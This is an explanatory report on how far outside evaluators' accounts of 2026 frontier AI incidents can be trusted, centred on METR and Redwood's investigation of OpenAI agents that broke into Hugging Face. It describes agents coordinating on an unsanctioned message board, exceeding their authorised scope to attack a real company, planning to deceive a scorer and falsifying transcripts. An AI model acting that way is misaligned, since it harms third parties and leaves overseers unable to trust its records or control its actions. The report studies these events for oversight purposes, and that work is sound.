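# Can outside evaluators' reports on frontier AI incidents be trusted, and what must they disclose?

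## What are third-party reports on AI incidents, and what does trusting one involve?

In a third-party report on an AI incident, an organisation other than the model's developer describes an event in which an AI system did something its operators had not authorised. The event counts as an incident whether or not harm followed. Several such reports appeared in the summer of 2026, after models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into the computer systems of real organisations during security tests. The reports came from third-party evaluators, which are organisations that test AI models built by others or investigate how those models behave.

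Investigating incidents is a recent addition to outside evaluators' work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a guide from the developers' industry body, gives three reasons for bringing in outsiders: to check tests the developer has already run, to test the model again by different methods, and to supply expertise the developer lacks. All three concern a model's capabilities and safeguards. More than a hundred researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking developers to also let outsiders assess significant incidents of real-world harm.

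A neutral party seldom holds the evidence about an AI incident. If an agent misbehaves inside a company, the company holds the records and outsiders see only what it agrees to share. Evaluators hold the records of incidents in their own tests, but they may also be at fault. Huo (2026) reported for the US broadcaster NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators while questions persisted about the field's science and independence.

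### A test run, from prompt to log

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. On its own, it reads and writes text. It becomes an agent when software called a harness lets it work on a task over many steps, running commands and using tools. The harness gives the model its task, tools and limits, and records what it does. The commands run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which the agent is supposed to stay. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. A transcript is the record of a run, made up of the agent's reasoning (its chain of thought), its commands and their results.

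Most of the tests behind the 2026 incidents were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the evaluator hides a piece of secret text, the flag, and the agent has to obtain it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the usual form as a fictional scenario with a flag on another machine in the network and no prescribed method for breaking in.

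A simpler version for beginners uses Inspect, an open-source harness published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). One of its ready-made tests, Inspect Evals' *InterCode*, includes a challenge whose prompt asks the agent to find a hidden flag, a string in the form picoCTF{…}, and names a file it can read that contains the flag, unpackme.flag.py. In a run with the settings from AISI's *Tutorial*, the harness starts a container, a walled-off Linux system that serves as the sandbox, and copies the challenge file into it. The model reads the prompt, reasons about what to try and requests a command, such as one that prints the file. The harness runs the command inside the container and returns the output. The model then reasons about the output and requests another command, and so on until it submits an answer or reaches a limit of 30 messages. It may submit up to three times. A scorer checks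 whether the answer contains the flag. The harness then logs the task, the correct answer, the score, the timing and the messages.

The scorer in this example checks only for the right string, so an agent that worked out the flag would get the same score as one that copied it from an answer key on the internet. An evaluator could tell them apart only by reading the transcript. Network access therefore matters even in a harmless puzzle. The maintainers of the InterCode test left out 22 of its original 100 challenges because those need the internet.

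The 2026 incidents involved the same parts on a larger scale. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs, which staff searched with automated scanning and expert reading. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs to find its three incidents. In these tests, the evaluators had switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking requests in public products, to measure the most a model could do.

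### Who writes the reports

Six organisations recur in what follows.

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is its account of how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.
- Redwood Research is an AI safety research group. One of its staff, Ryan Greenblatt, worked on that investigation under contract to METR.
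- AISI is a British government body. As Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, notes, it belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is AISI's American counterpart. In a joint assessment with AISI, CAISI (2026) found the Chinese model Kimi K3 well behind the latest frontier models in hacking ability.
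- Irregular is a security-testing company in Tel Aviv that runs test environments for developers. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among its clients and puts its reported valuation in September 2025 at $450 million.
- Frontier Security is a US startup that sells evaluations of AI models. eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* describes its test of Kimi K3 and the dispute that followed over how the firm had configured it.

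### What the authors have to gain or lose

An author's stake depends on its position in the incident, and on that basis the reports divide into invited investigations, self-reports and unilateral reports.

In an invited investigation, a developer lets outsiders examine one of its own incidents, as OpenAI did with METR and Redwood Research. The outsiders see evidence that almost nobody else can and have a chance to set a precedent, but they risk not being invited again. METR took no fee, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. In a footnote, it wrote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, that it was aware its report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders again, and that these considerations affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its substantive conclusions. METR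 deserves credit for this disclosure, which alerts readers to the likeliest effect, a softening of tone or emphasis, but readers still can't tell which sentences were affected. The same pressure to preserve relationships will recur because the field is small. Within days of each other, Anthropic and AISI both announced that they were discussing reviews of their own incidents with METR.

In a self-report, an evaluator describes a failure of its own test. AISI can run models with the filters off only because developers trust it to, so a lapse threatens that trust and its standing in government. Publishing a report earns it credit for candour and lets it frame the event. Its incident report shows both candour and framing. AISI conceded that it had no monitoring that could have caught the behaviour sooner. It also called the agents' conduct exactly the sort of thing it exists to uncover, which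 makes a failure of control look more like a discovery, though it can be both.

Irregular's position is more commercial, since the developers whose models it tests are its customers. The public learned of its misconfigured test environment largely from those customers, who have their own interest in who gets blamed. In a statement carried by The News' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration*, Meta attributed its incident to a misconfiguration by Irregular. Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and its partner, and said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. In Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*, Irregular presented the discoveries as proof that rigorous testing is needed and promised a white paper.

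According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools. This doesn't fit Anthropic's account well. Anthropic says its models got in through weak passwords and similar basic gaps and found no complex vulnerabilities, which would do little to advertise their abilities.

A unilateral report is produced without the participation of the model's developer. Frontier Security could test Kimi K3 without help from its developer, Moonshot AI, because the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it. The firm therefore had no access to lose, but it could gain publicity, and unilateral reports are published without a developer's corrections. Early coverage, such as The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment, researchers say*, relayed the firm's claim that the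 model had escaped its test environment. Two days later, according to ComplexDiscovery, the firm clarified that its allowlist, the list of outside addresses that a sandbox may reach, had included the code-hosting site GitHub. Government bodies that assess foreign models have no service to sell, but their governments have a stake in how those models compare with domestic ones.

### Three questions of trust

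Whatever the author's position, a reader has to judge whether the test was safe, whether the findings follow from the evidence, and whether the author was free to say what it found.

Trusting a report also involves knowing whether the test was set up safely, which reflects on the evaluator's competence and affects what an agent's actions mean. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access when they did, so a model that came upon a real company could take it for part of the exercise. AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose, but OpenAI (2026) pointed out in its own account of that test that nobody had explicitly told them what they could and could not do online. A reader needs these details to judge whether an agent was disobedient or confused.

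Many realistic tests require access to the internet or file systems, and AISI built its own sandboxing tools partly because some existing ones blocked that access. An open connection is therefore not a fault in itself, but the evaluator needs to know it exists and monitor it. Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April 2026, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew of the misconfiguration until late July.

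Trusting a report involves judging whether its findings follow from the evidence. AISI explained that it reads transcripts as well as counting passes because a software bug can keep an agent from solving a task and make it look weaker than it is. In incident reports, the difficulty is more often establishing the agent's motive. A transcript records what the agent did, and the agent's reasoning gives clues to why, but AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions and could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting on the real world. The volume of evidence is another difficulty. METR worked from about 1,300 very long transcripts and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that it described as often unreliable.

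Third-party reports are hard to check by rerunning the tests. According to the Frontier Model Forum, models do not behave identically twice, and an exact repeat may require techniques or infrastructure that a company will not share. In the OpenAI case, METR could not query the main model involved. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity after Cotra took part in METR's investigation, argues that talk of "verifying" safety claims is premature because no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. If that is right, the evidence in a report is worth much more than the evaluator's verdict.

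Trust in a report depends partly on whether its author was free to say what it found. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, that developers neither own nor govern them, and that no payment depend on the findings. It also asks evaluators to be open about their access and the terms of the work. OpenAI's agreement with METR gave the company the right to remove non-public information, so METR did not have full editorial control. METR addressed this by stating on the first page of its report that, apart from the redactions it notes, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

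Written terms do not cover every pressure on an evaluator. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, a critique of the forum's independence rules, Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines an evaluator who is offered a job by the company he is testing and fears that he will lose the job and the next invitation if his report is anything short of glowing. The example is exaggerated, but METR's footnote describes a milder form of the same worry about access.

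A good answer to one question does not settle the others. AISI's test was poorly contained, but AISI was frank about how. Although Frontier Security was independent of developers, its first claim went further than its evidence. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, so even a flawless reading of the transcripts would not answer the question about safety.

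### The disclosures of July and August 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which had reported an intrusion by an AI agent the week before. By 29 July Hugging Face had published its own 23-page report (Fortune, 2026), and OpenAI had named METR and Redwood Research as outside assessors. On 30 July Anthropic reported that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests in Irregular's environment. On 4 August AISI published its report on the 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models. The same day OpenAI gave its account of that incident and a separate one at Irregular. On 5 August, the date given in a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had hacked an unnamed organisation during a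 test. On 6 August Frontier Security announced its findings on Kimi K3, which it clarified on 8 August. On 26 August OpenAI released a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research released their 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

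## On what terms did outsiders investigate OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, and what did they find?

METR and Redwood Research worked under terms that gave OpenAI a large say in what they examined and published. Their report still explains the agents' behaviour better than OpenAI's own report does.

OpenAI brought in outside investigators while it was under pressure to explain the incident. On 24 July 2026, three days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, and its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that the company was still investigating. OpenAI reached an agreement with the investigators on 29 July, and they started work on its premises that evening.

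### What the agents did

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task names a piece of software and a known flaw in it, and the agent has to use that flaw to obtain a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many of the tasks turned out to be impossible because the flaw could not be used to obtain the flag.

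According to METR, on 8 July an agent stuck on one of these tasks left a request for help in a store of software packages that all the agents could reach. Other agents replied, and within a few hours more than 50 were posting. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned message board.

METR found that within four hours the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which gave them an answer to every task. They held back from submitting these answers because they had inferred from the ExploitGym paper that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They spent the following days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have received full marks at once.

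Much of this work was organised. One agent with an unusually large budget directed hundreds of others, and METR estimates that it sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. It had recruiters find agents near the end of their runs and persuade them to risk failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Some agents also worked on falsifying their own transcripts, with limited success.

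The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. By the next afternoon, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part, including over 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. A large share of the runs stopped early on 12 July for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

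METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour to find out why they joined. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or the transcripts of earlier attempts. When the classifying agents had to pick one main motive, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for roughly 30%. METR did not have time to inspect these labels carefully, so the exact split is uncertain. But the ranking fits the rest of the record, since most of the board's traffic before the attack was about fooling the scorer.

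The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that the user had authorised only the target server. Another accepted that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. METR based this finding on a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, so the frequency of such reasoning is less certain. A search of the full set found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

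Ethical objections sometimes stopped an agent. One agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and another agent vetoed the email as social engineering. The first agent complied, though it had found the email account in a system the agents had already hacked.

About 95% of the agents involved were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

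### What the agreement covered

Two METR staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, carried out the investigation with Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, although the original plan was for one visit of two days. The agreement limited them to seven questions:

- Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or intend to release them?
- What instructions did the agents receive?
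- What did the agents do, and in what order?
- How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
- Did they take active steps to conceal their actions?
- Did separate agents collaborate to a significant degree, and how?
- Did the nature of ExploitGym contribute to the behaviour?

The first six questions closely resemble ones from a post that METR had published the day before on how to investigate such incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh. It is a fair question, but also the one most likely to shift responsibility from OpenAI's model to a test. METR's answer is largely yes, because an impossible task drives an agent to look for ways to cheat. METR also pointed out that tens of thousands of agents were running at once, some with budgets large enough to last for days, and those were OpenAI's choices.

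Three topics from METR's earlier post did not make it into the agreement:

- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training and how to address it

The two sides also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes.

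OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose the first because a model gained administrator access to the package store for the first time that day, and the second because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. METR's transcripts support the second date, but under the agreement METR could not check the first. In practice, nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The limits excluded the message boards that agents had been using in training since May, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July.

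Because of these exclusions, the investigators could establish what the agents did to Hugging Face but could not judge whether OpenAI should have foreseen it. The excluded topics include most of those on which the investigators could have faulted the company rather than the model.

### What the investigators could see and use

Within those limits, OpenAI gave the investigators generous access. It supplied a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought, and attested that it had not redacted the transcripts. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask the company to find and collect the records they wanted.

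They also had no access to the research model. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. Locking away a model that has led a break-in makes sense for security, but it ruled out experiments. With access, METR could have changed one condition at a time, for example by removing the impossible tasks or telling agents explicitly that outside systems were off limits, to see whether the behaviour persisted. Instead, METR judged ExploitGym's role by reading transcripts.

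OpenAI has reported an experiment of roughly this kind. After the incident, it built a test of how readily a model breaks into infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It found that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with a public product's harness and standing instructions. OpenAI did not say which model it had tested. It credited ChatGPT's harness for the reduction in one passage and the harness of Codex, its coding agent, in another. These may be two results or one, and METR could not investigate because safeguards were out of scope.

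METR used free credit from OpenAI to run AI agents that read and summarised the transcripts. The agents ran mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reported that the researchers warned that relying on AI in this way could weaken the investigation.

The credit is a weak inducement because it can only be spent on OpenAI's models. It matters more because it made METR dependent on OpenAI. METR says it could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI assistance. OpenAI also had to switch off cyber classifiers that were interfering with the analysis and raise tenfold the limit on how much text METR could process per minute. A company could frustrate an investigation by simply leaving its standard limits in place.

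### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information, but METR was free to describe the scope and terms of the work in outline. OpenAI used this right regularly, usually to protect its intellectual property.

The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought. OpenAI limited the published version to thirty, so METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. This makes the findings on motive harder to check, because they depend heavily on the agents' own wording. That wording is often cryptic, and METR says it was sometimes unsure what a passage meant. Where the report paraphrases a passage, readers can't compare METR's interpretation with the original words.

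OpenAI also removed from METR's report figures for the agents' budgets, details of how often their sandboxes reset, and some context about how it had trained and used the research model. OpenAI's own report, published the same day, described the model as an attempt to advance persistence and collaboration between agents, among other abilities. Because OpenAI published this information about the model's training, readers can't tell how much of what it cut from METR's report remains secret.

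METR's main protection against harmful cuts is its first-page statement that OpenAI removed nothing important beyond the cuts the report notes. For each cut, METR tried to agree with OpenAI on wording that would tell readers what kind of material was missing. If OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let METR describe the removal, METR could not honestly have made that statement. This makes it hard for a company to suppress a major finding unnoticed.

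The assurance is narrower than it may appear:

- METR decides what counts as important, and readers can't see the removed material to judge for themselves.
- The conclusions in question are answers to the seven agreed questions. A fact about OpenAI's safeguards could be very important without affecting any of them.
- The statement makes an exception for cuts that the report notes, however serious they are. The missing context about the research model's training falls into this category.
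- It covers only removals. OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and METR changed their structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response.

The last gap is the most troubling because METR says that here its concern about future invitations "impacted judgment calls we made". OpenAI sent comments or cuts four times between 2 and 24 August. Some of the resulting changes were corrections, but only the earlier drafts would show whether others made the findings sound milder.

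### The criticism and the replies

Commentators soon objected to these terms. Some thought that three people and six days were far too few for an incident of this size, and asked why the investigation had left out the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems. Others argued that if agents had learned to collaborate before July, METR could not explain the attack without the records from that period and should have withdrawn publicly when it didn't get them.

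The harshest critics said that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could edit it, decline to invite METR next time, or stop providing free credit. They contrasted METR's position with that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, whose investigators do not need an airline's goodwill to examine a crash. They also complained that OpenAI was taking credit for openness without accepting real scrutiny. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the summary post accompanying its technical report, describes METR and Redwood's work as an independent investigation.

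The critics are right that an investigation is not independent in the ordinary sense if its subject chooses the questions, supplies the evidence and can cut the text. That doesn't make the findings wrong, and the published report still includes material damaging to OpenAI, describing hundreds of its agents knowingly attacking another company. Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), a post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, describes OpenAI's report as a disappointment that mostly confirmed what was already known, and METR's as far more startling. This is one reader's opinion and doesn't show what OpenAI removed, but it suggests that the outsiders added a good deal.

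OpenAI twice widened the investigators' access, which counts in the arrangement's favour. After the first visit, METR wrote that it could not draw confident conclusions, and OpenAI invited it back. On 3 August METR asked for a broader set of records but offered to go ahead without them if it could state the gaps clearly. OpenAI chose that option, saying that collecting the records would take substantial extra time. It changed course after METR warned in its second draft that important events might be missing and OpenAI itself found that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had, and invited the team back for a third visit.

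OpenAI deserves credit for allowing more than the two days it had agreed to, but the extension also shows how much the investigation depended on its goodwill. METR learned only on the third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of some transcripts. If OpenAI had kept to the original plan, the published report would have had the same authors and the same seven questions but lacked one of its most important findings.

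Readers have to take METR's other reply, that it stands by its substantive claims, largely on trust, as they do not have the transcripts.

METR was probably right to stay rather than withdraw in protest. It disclosed the main limits near the start of the report, where readers could take them into account. A public refusal would have drawn attention to OpenAI's terms but left the public with much less evidence about the agents' reasoning.

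### How OpenAI's own account compares

OpenAI and METR published their reports on the same day. OpenAI had read METR's drafts and drawn on its findings, but METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it. Both relied on records that OpenAI had collected. Agreement between the reports, such as on the leading role of the research model and the effect of impossible tasks, is therefore weaker confirmation than two separate investigations would provide.

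OpenAI and METR's most important disagreement is about the agents' motive. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, and treated the attack as an attempt to steal answers. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. OpenAI's summary post is closer to METR's view than to the technical report. It describes agents that had obtained the correct flag days earlier and kept attacking Hugging Face because they thought the flag alone would not be enough.

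METR's explanation is more convincing, since agents that already had the answers had little reason to steal them. The difference matters for safety because an agent that studies how to deceive its scorer undermines the method developers use to find out what their models do, while copying an answer spoils one test result.

The accounts also seem to conflict over falsified records. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, all apparently small tests. The two may be referring to different records, but OpenAI had received METR's finding a week before publication and could have explained the difference.

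Some of the numbers also differ. METR counted two working credentials in the 10 July discovery, and OpenAI counted 14. METR cited an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI reported that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. If both figures are accurate, models may have passed some impossible tasks by cheating, which OpenAI's scorer would not have detected because it checked only the flag.

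OpenAI's report is most valuable on the events that METR could not examine, including the warnings that the company missed. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to agents using the package store as a message board during an ExploitGym test, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and a new message board appeared on its systems a day later. The company did not detect the activity that led it to discover the Hugging Face attack until 19 July, six days after the attack ended.

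These admissions by OpenAI are easy to believe because they damage the company. OpenAI was less frank in the technical report, where it wrote that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, than in the summary post, where it wrote that they "should have".

Claims in OpenAI's favour need more support. OpenAI says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But it had used hindsight to tune the monitors in its review to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. If the current system includes those improvements, catching this incident is an easy test and weak evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar one. OpenAI also says that the security company CrowdStrike helped to validate its key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI, partly in support of its lawyers.

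OpenAI also gives the only account of the behaviour's origins. It found that during a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for unintended tools. Training sometimes rewarded them for this. OpenAI believes the message boards grew out of training agents to collaborate through an approved tool. An OpenAI researcher had suggested a similar explanation to METR, but the agreement did not allow METR to pursue it.

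OpenAI nevertheless described the incident as an outlier, produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. That description is hard to reconcile with its own training data or with the accounts of several of its researchers, who told METR that these models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. If the behaviour came from training, fixing one faulty test will not prevent it from recurring, and later models trained in similar ways may share it. METR had wanted any investigation of this kind to cover the wider pattern and its origins in training, but the agreement excluded both.

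## How can a reader tell whether investigators saw all the evidence?

A reader can tell only if the investigators compared the records they received with a separate record of what happened and published the result. METR did this for the attack on Hugging Face, and first found that OpenAI's transcripts covered a minority of it. After OpenAI supplied more transcripts, METR repeated the comparison and traced nearly every sampled message to an agent in the expanded set. Other evaluators could use this method, but it can miss things. Even complete records must also be genuine, and someone has to read them.

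If a company hands over 285 transcripts and keeps another thousand, the 285 may still form a coherent story and look much like a complete set. METR could look for gaps because the agents' message board was a separate record of their activity. An agent or its script had posted each message, so a transcript somewhere should contain the command that posted it. METR could draw messages at random and look for those commands to estimate how much of the board's activity its transcripts covered.

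### How the first selection could have misled

METR started with about 80 transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the board. It asked for broader data and received about 200 more transcripts, then a full copy of the board late on the last day of its first visit. On the second visit, OpenAI explained that it had picked these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems or of the vulnerabilities agents had exploited.

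This is a sensible way to find attackers quickly, but it selects agents by the outcome under investigation. An investigator couldn't use the resulting set to estimate what share of the agents on the board joined the attack, because almost every agent in it will have joined, whatever the true share. The set would include few agents that read about the attack and stayed out, and few whose earlier work led up to it without mentioning Hugging Face. A search for known signs also tends to return the parts of an incident that the company already understands.

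The early set of transcripts limited what METR could understand. METR mistook part of a leading agent's name for the label of a project phase, and after two visits it was still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. A report based only on those transcripts would probably have understated how organised the agents were and missed the falsified records.

One important finding still depends on the early set. To find out whether agents knew the attack was outside their task, METR drew a small sample from the 285 early transcripts. It later ran twelve scans on its full collection but didn't check this again. The selection does limited harm here because the finding is about attackers, which the search was designed to find. It would matter more for a claim about how agents on the board behaved in general.

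OpenAI's selection rule is also partly unclear. Its search terms included the address of the message board, yet a later search for that address alone returned 1,196 transcripts. OpenAI must have narrowed the first results further or searched a smaller pool, and METR does not say which. A report should therefore state which runs the company searched, which terms it used, and how it chose among the matches.

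### Tracing messages back to their authors

About 87% of the board's roughly 1.2 million entries were fragments of files that agents had split up to share. METR set these aside, identified about 63,000 messages among the remaining entries, and sampled from those messages.

In the first test, METR drew 100 messages, judged that 15 concerned the attack, and matched only three of those to writers in its transcripts. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and matched six of the 15. In a larger version of the test, OpenAI drew 2,000 messages, kept about 300 that were very clearly about the attack, and matched 25% of these. The search had missed some writers, so the true share was probably slightly higher, and OpenAI put it at roughly 30%.

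OpenAI then ran a much simpler search, similar to one METR had proposed. It collected every ExploitGym transcript from the two models between 7 and 13 July that contained both the board's address and the prefix agents used for their messages. This produced the 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Together with the early set, which overlapped with these, METR now had about 1,300 transcripts.

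Because this rule is simple, anyone with access to OpenAI's records could rerun the search and compare the results, and readers can see what the search would miss.

METR repeated its test on the final set with a fresh sample of 100 messages. An AI agent searched the transcripts exhaustively and found the exact action that wrote 93 of them. For six more, it found the agent responsible but not the action. It could not trace the last one. (METR's breakdown contains a small slip, since its categories add up to 101.)

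The partly traced messages show why some activity is missing. Three appeared on the board between half an hour and three and a half hours after the transcript of the agent that wrote them ended, so some transcripts probably end before the agent stopped working. In two other cases, a sandbox had reset and lost the record of the agent's recent work.

### What samples of this size support

METR did not publish margins of error for these tests, but readers can work them out from its counts. A 95% Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true share. If someone drew many random samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. For k messages traced out of n, with p = k/n and z = 1.96, the interval is:

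(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For three out of 15, p is 0.2. The formula gives a midpoint of 0.26 and a margin of 0.19, so the interval runs from 7% to 45%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for small samples and for shares near 0% or 100%. For 99 out of 100, it gives an upper limit of 101%.

| Transcripts tested | Messages traced | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
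|---|---|---|---|
| Early set, METR's search | 3 of 15 | 20% | 7% to 45% |
| Early set, OpenAI's search for the same messages | 6 of 15 | 40% | 20% to 64% |
| Early set, OpenAI's larger sample | about 75 of 300 | 25% | 20% to 30% |
| Final set, exact action found | 93 of 100 | 93% | 86% to 97% |
| Final set, agent found | 99 of 100 | 99% | 95% to almost 100% |

Three out of 15 is just enough to support what METR told OpenAI in its second draft, that METR's transcripts contained a minority of the attack-related activity. The sample was too small to show whether METR was missing nine tenths of the activity or a little over half, but it was enough for deciding whether to ask for more. OpenAI's larger sample resolved the uncertainty.

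The change from three to six shows that these intervals don't account for matches a search misses. Both searches looked for the same 15 messages, so sampling chance cannot explain the difference. METR's search had missed at least half of the authors it could have found. With six out of 15, the interval reaches 64%, so the sample no longer shows that METR had a minority.

A Wilson interval covers only sampling error, so a report should also state how often its search fails, since failed searches make a set look less complete than it is. False matches make it look more complete. They are a greater risk for the six messages that METR could not tie to an exact action, because METR attributed some of these from clues such as the agent's name, and agents occasionally posted under the wrong name.

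The final set's result of 93 out of 100 is consistent with METR's estimate that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, although the true figure could be as low as 86%. METR's claim that the agents in its set were responsible for "well over 95%" of board activity is slightly stronger than the sample supports, because the interval for 99 out of 100 begins just below 95%. Tracing 297 out of 300 would have raised the lower limit to 97%.

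METR's second estimate is that sandbox resets erased about 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. Its calculation first gave 7.5%, which METR considered too high. OpenAI redacted METR's reasons, so readers cannot check the adjustment.

### What the message test cannot detect

All these percentages describe activity on one message board, so an agent that attacked Hugging Face without posting on the board could not appear in the sample. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of the messages that agents exchanged through the package store. METR found this estimate plausible but did not investigate it carefully. OpenAI and METR also found agents sharing files through outside services.

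METR's scans suggest that these other channels carried a small share of the relevant traffic. However, most of the transcripts it scanned came from the search for the main board's address, so the scans would largely miss agents that used only other channels. Judging from the totals, roughly 100 of the 285 early transcripts did not match that search. Some may fall outside the search's dates, but others may belong to agents that took part in the intrusion without using the main board.

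Hugging Face's records could help close this gap. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published four days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents, describes a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. Investigators could pick events at random from that log and trace each one to a transcript, as METR did with messages. This would catch agents that attacked without sending messages. METR used Hugging Face's timeline for some technical details but does not report such a test.

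The period before 7 July is even harder to check. OpenAI assured METR that no critical steps were missing between 26 June and 6 July, when it replaced the package store and so cleared the earlier message board. METR saw one transcript from before the replacement. OpenAI says in its technical report that it preserved the old system's storage, so the earlier messages may still exist. Without a comparable test on those messages, readers can only rely on OpenAI's assurance about those ten days.

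### Working out when things happened

Several findings depend on the order of events, such as which agent started a project and which ones copied it. But the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each run. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the times of individual actions with the time and computing power available, so METR had to estimate them. A request log with the time of each call to the model would have solved the problem.

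METR estimated when each step happened from moments when the agent saw the time, for example by running a command that prints the date. Between two such readings, METR assumed the steps were evenly spaced. If an agent saw 10:00 and then, 60 steps later, 10:30, METR would place the twentieth step at 10:10. These estimates are inaccurate when one step takes far longer than the others. For steps before the first reading or after the last, METR extrapolated from nearby readings if at least four fitted a straight line. Otherwise it used the run's approximate start or end time.

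METR tested the method by hiding one known reading at a time and estimating it from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

These results somewhat overstate the method's accuracy. Clock readings tend to cluster, so most of the cases come from stretches where METR had plenty of readings nearby. Even with more cases of the same kind, the test would still provide little evidence about accuracy in stretches with few readings or at the beginnings and ends of runs, where METR warns that errors may reach hours.

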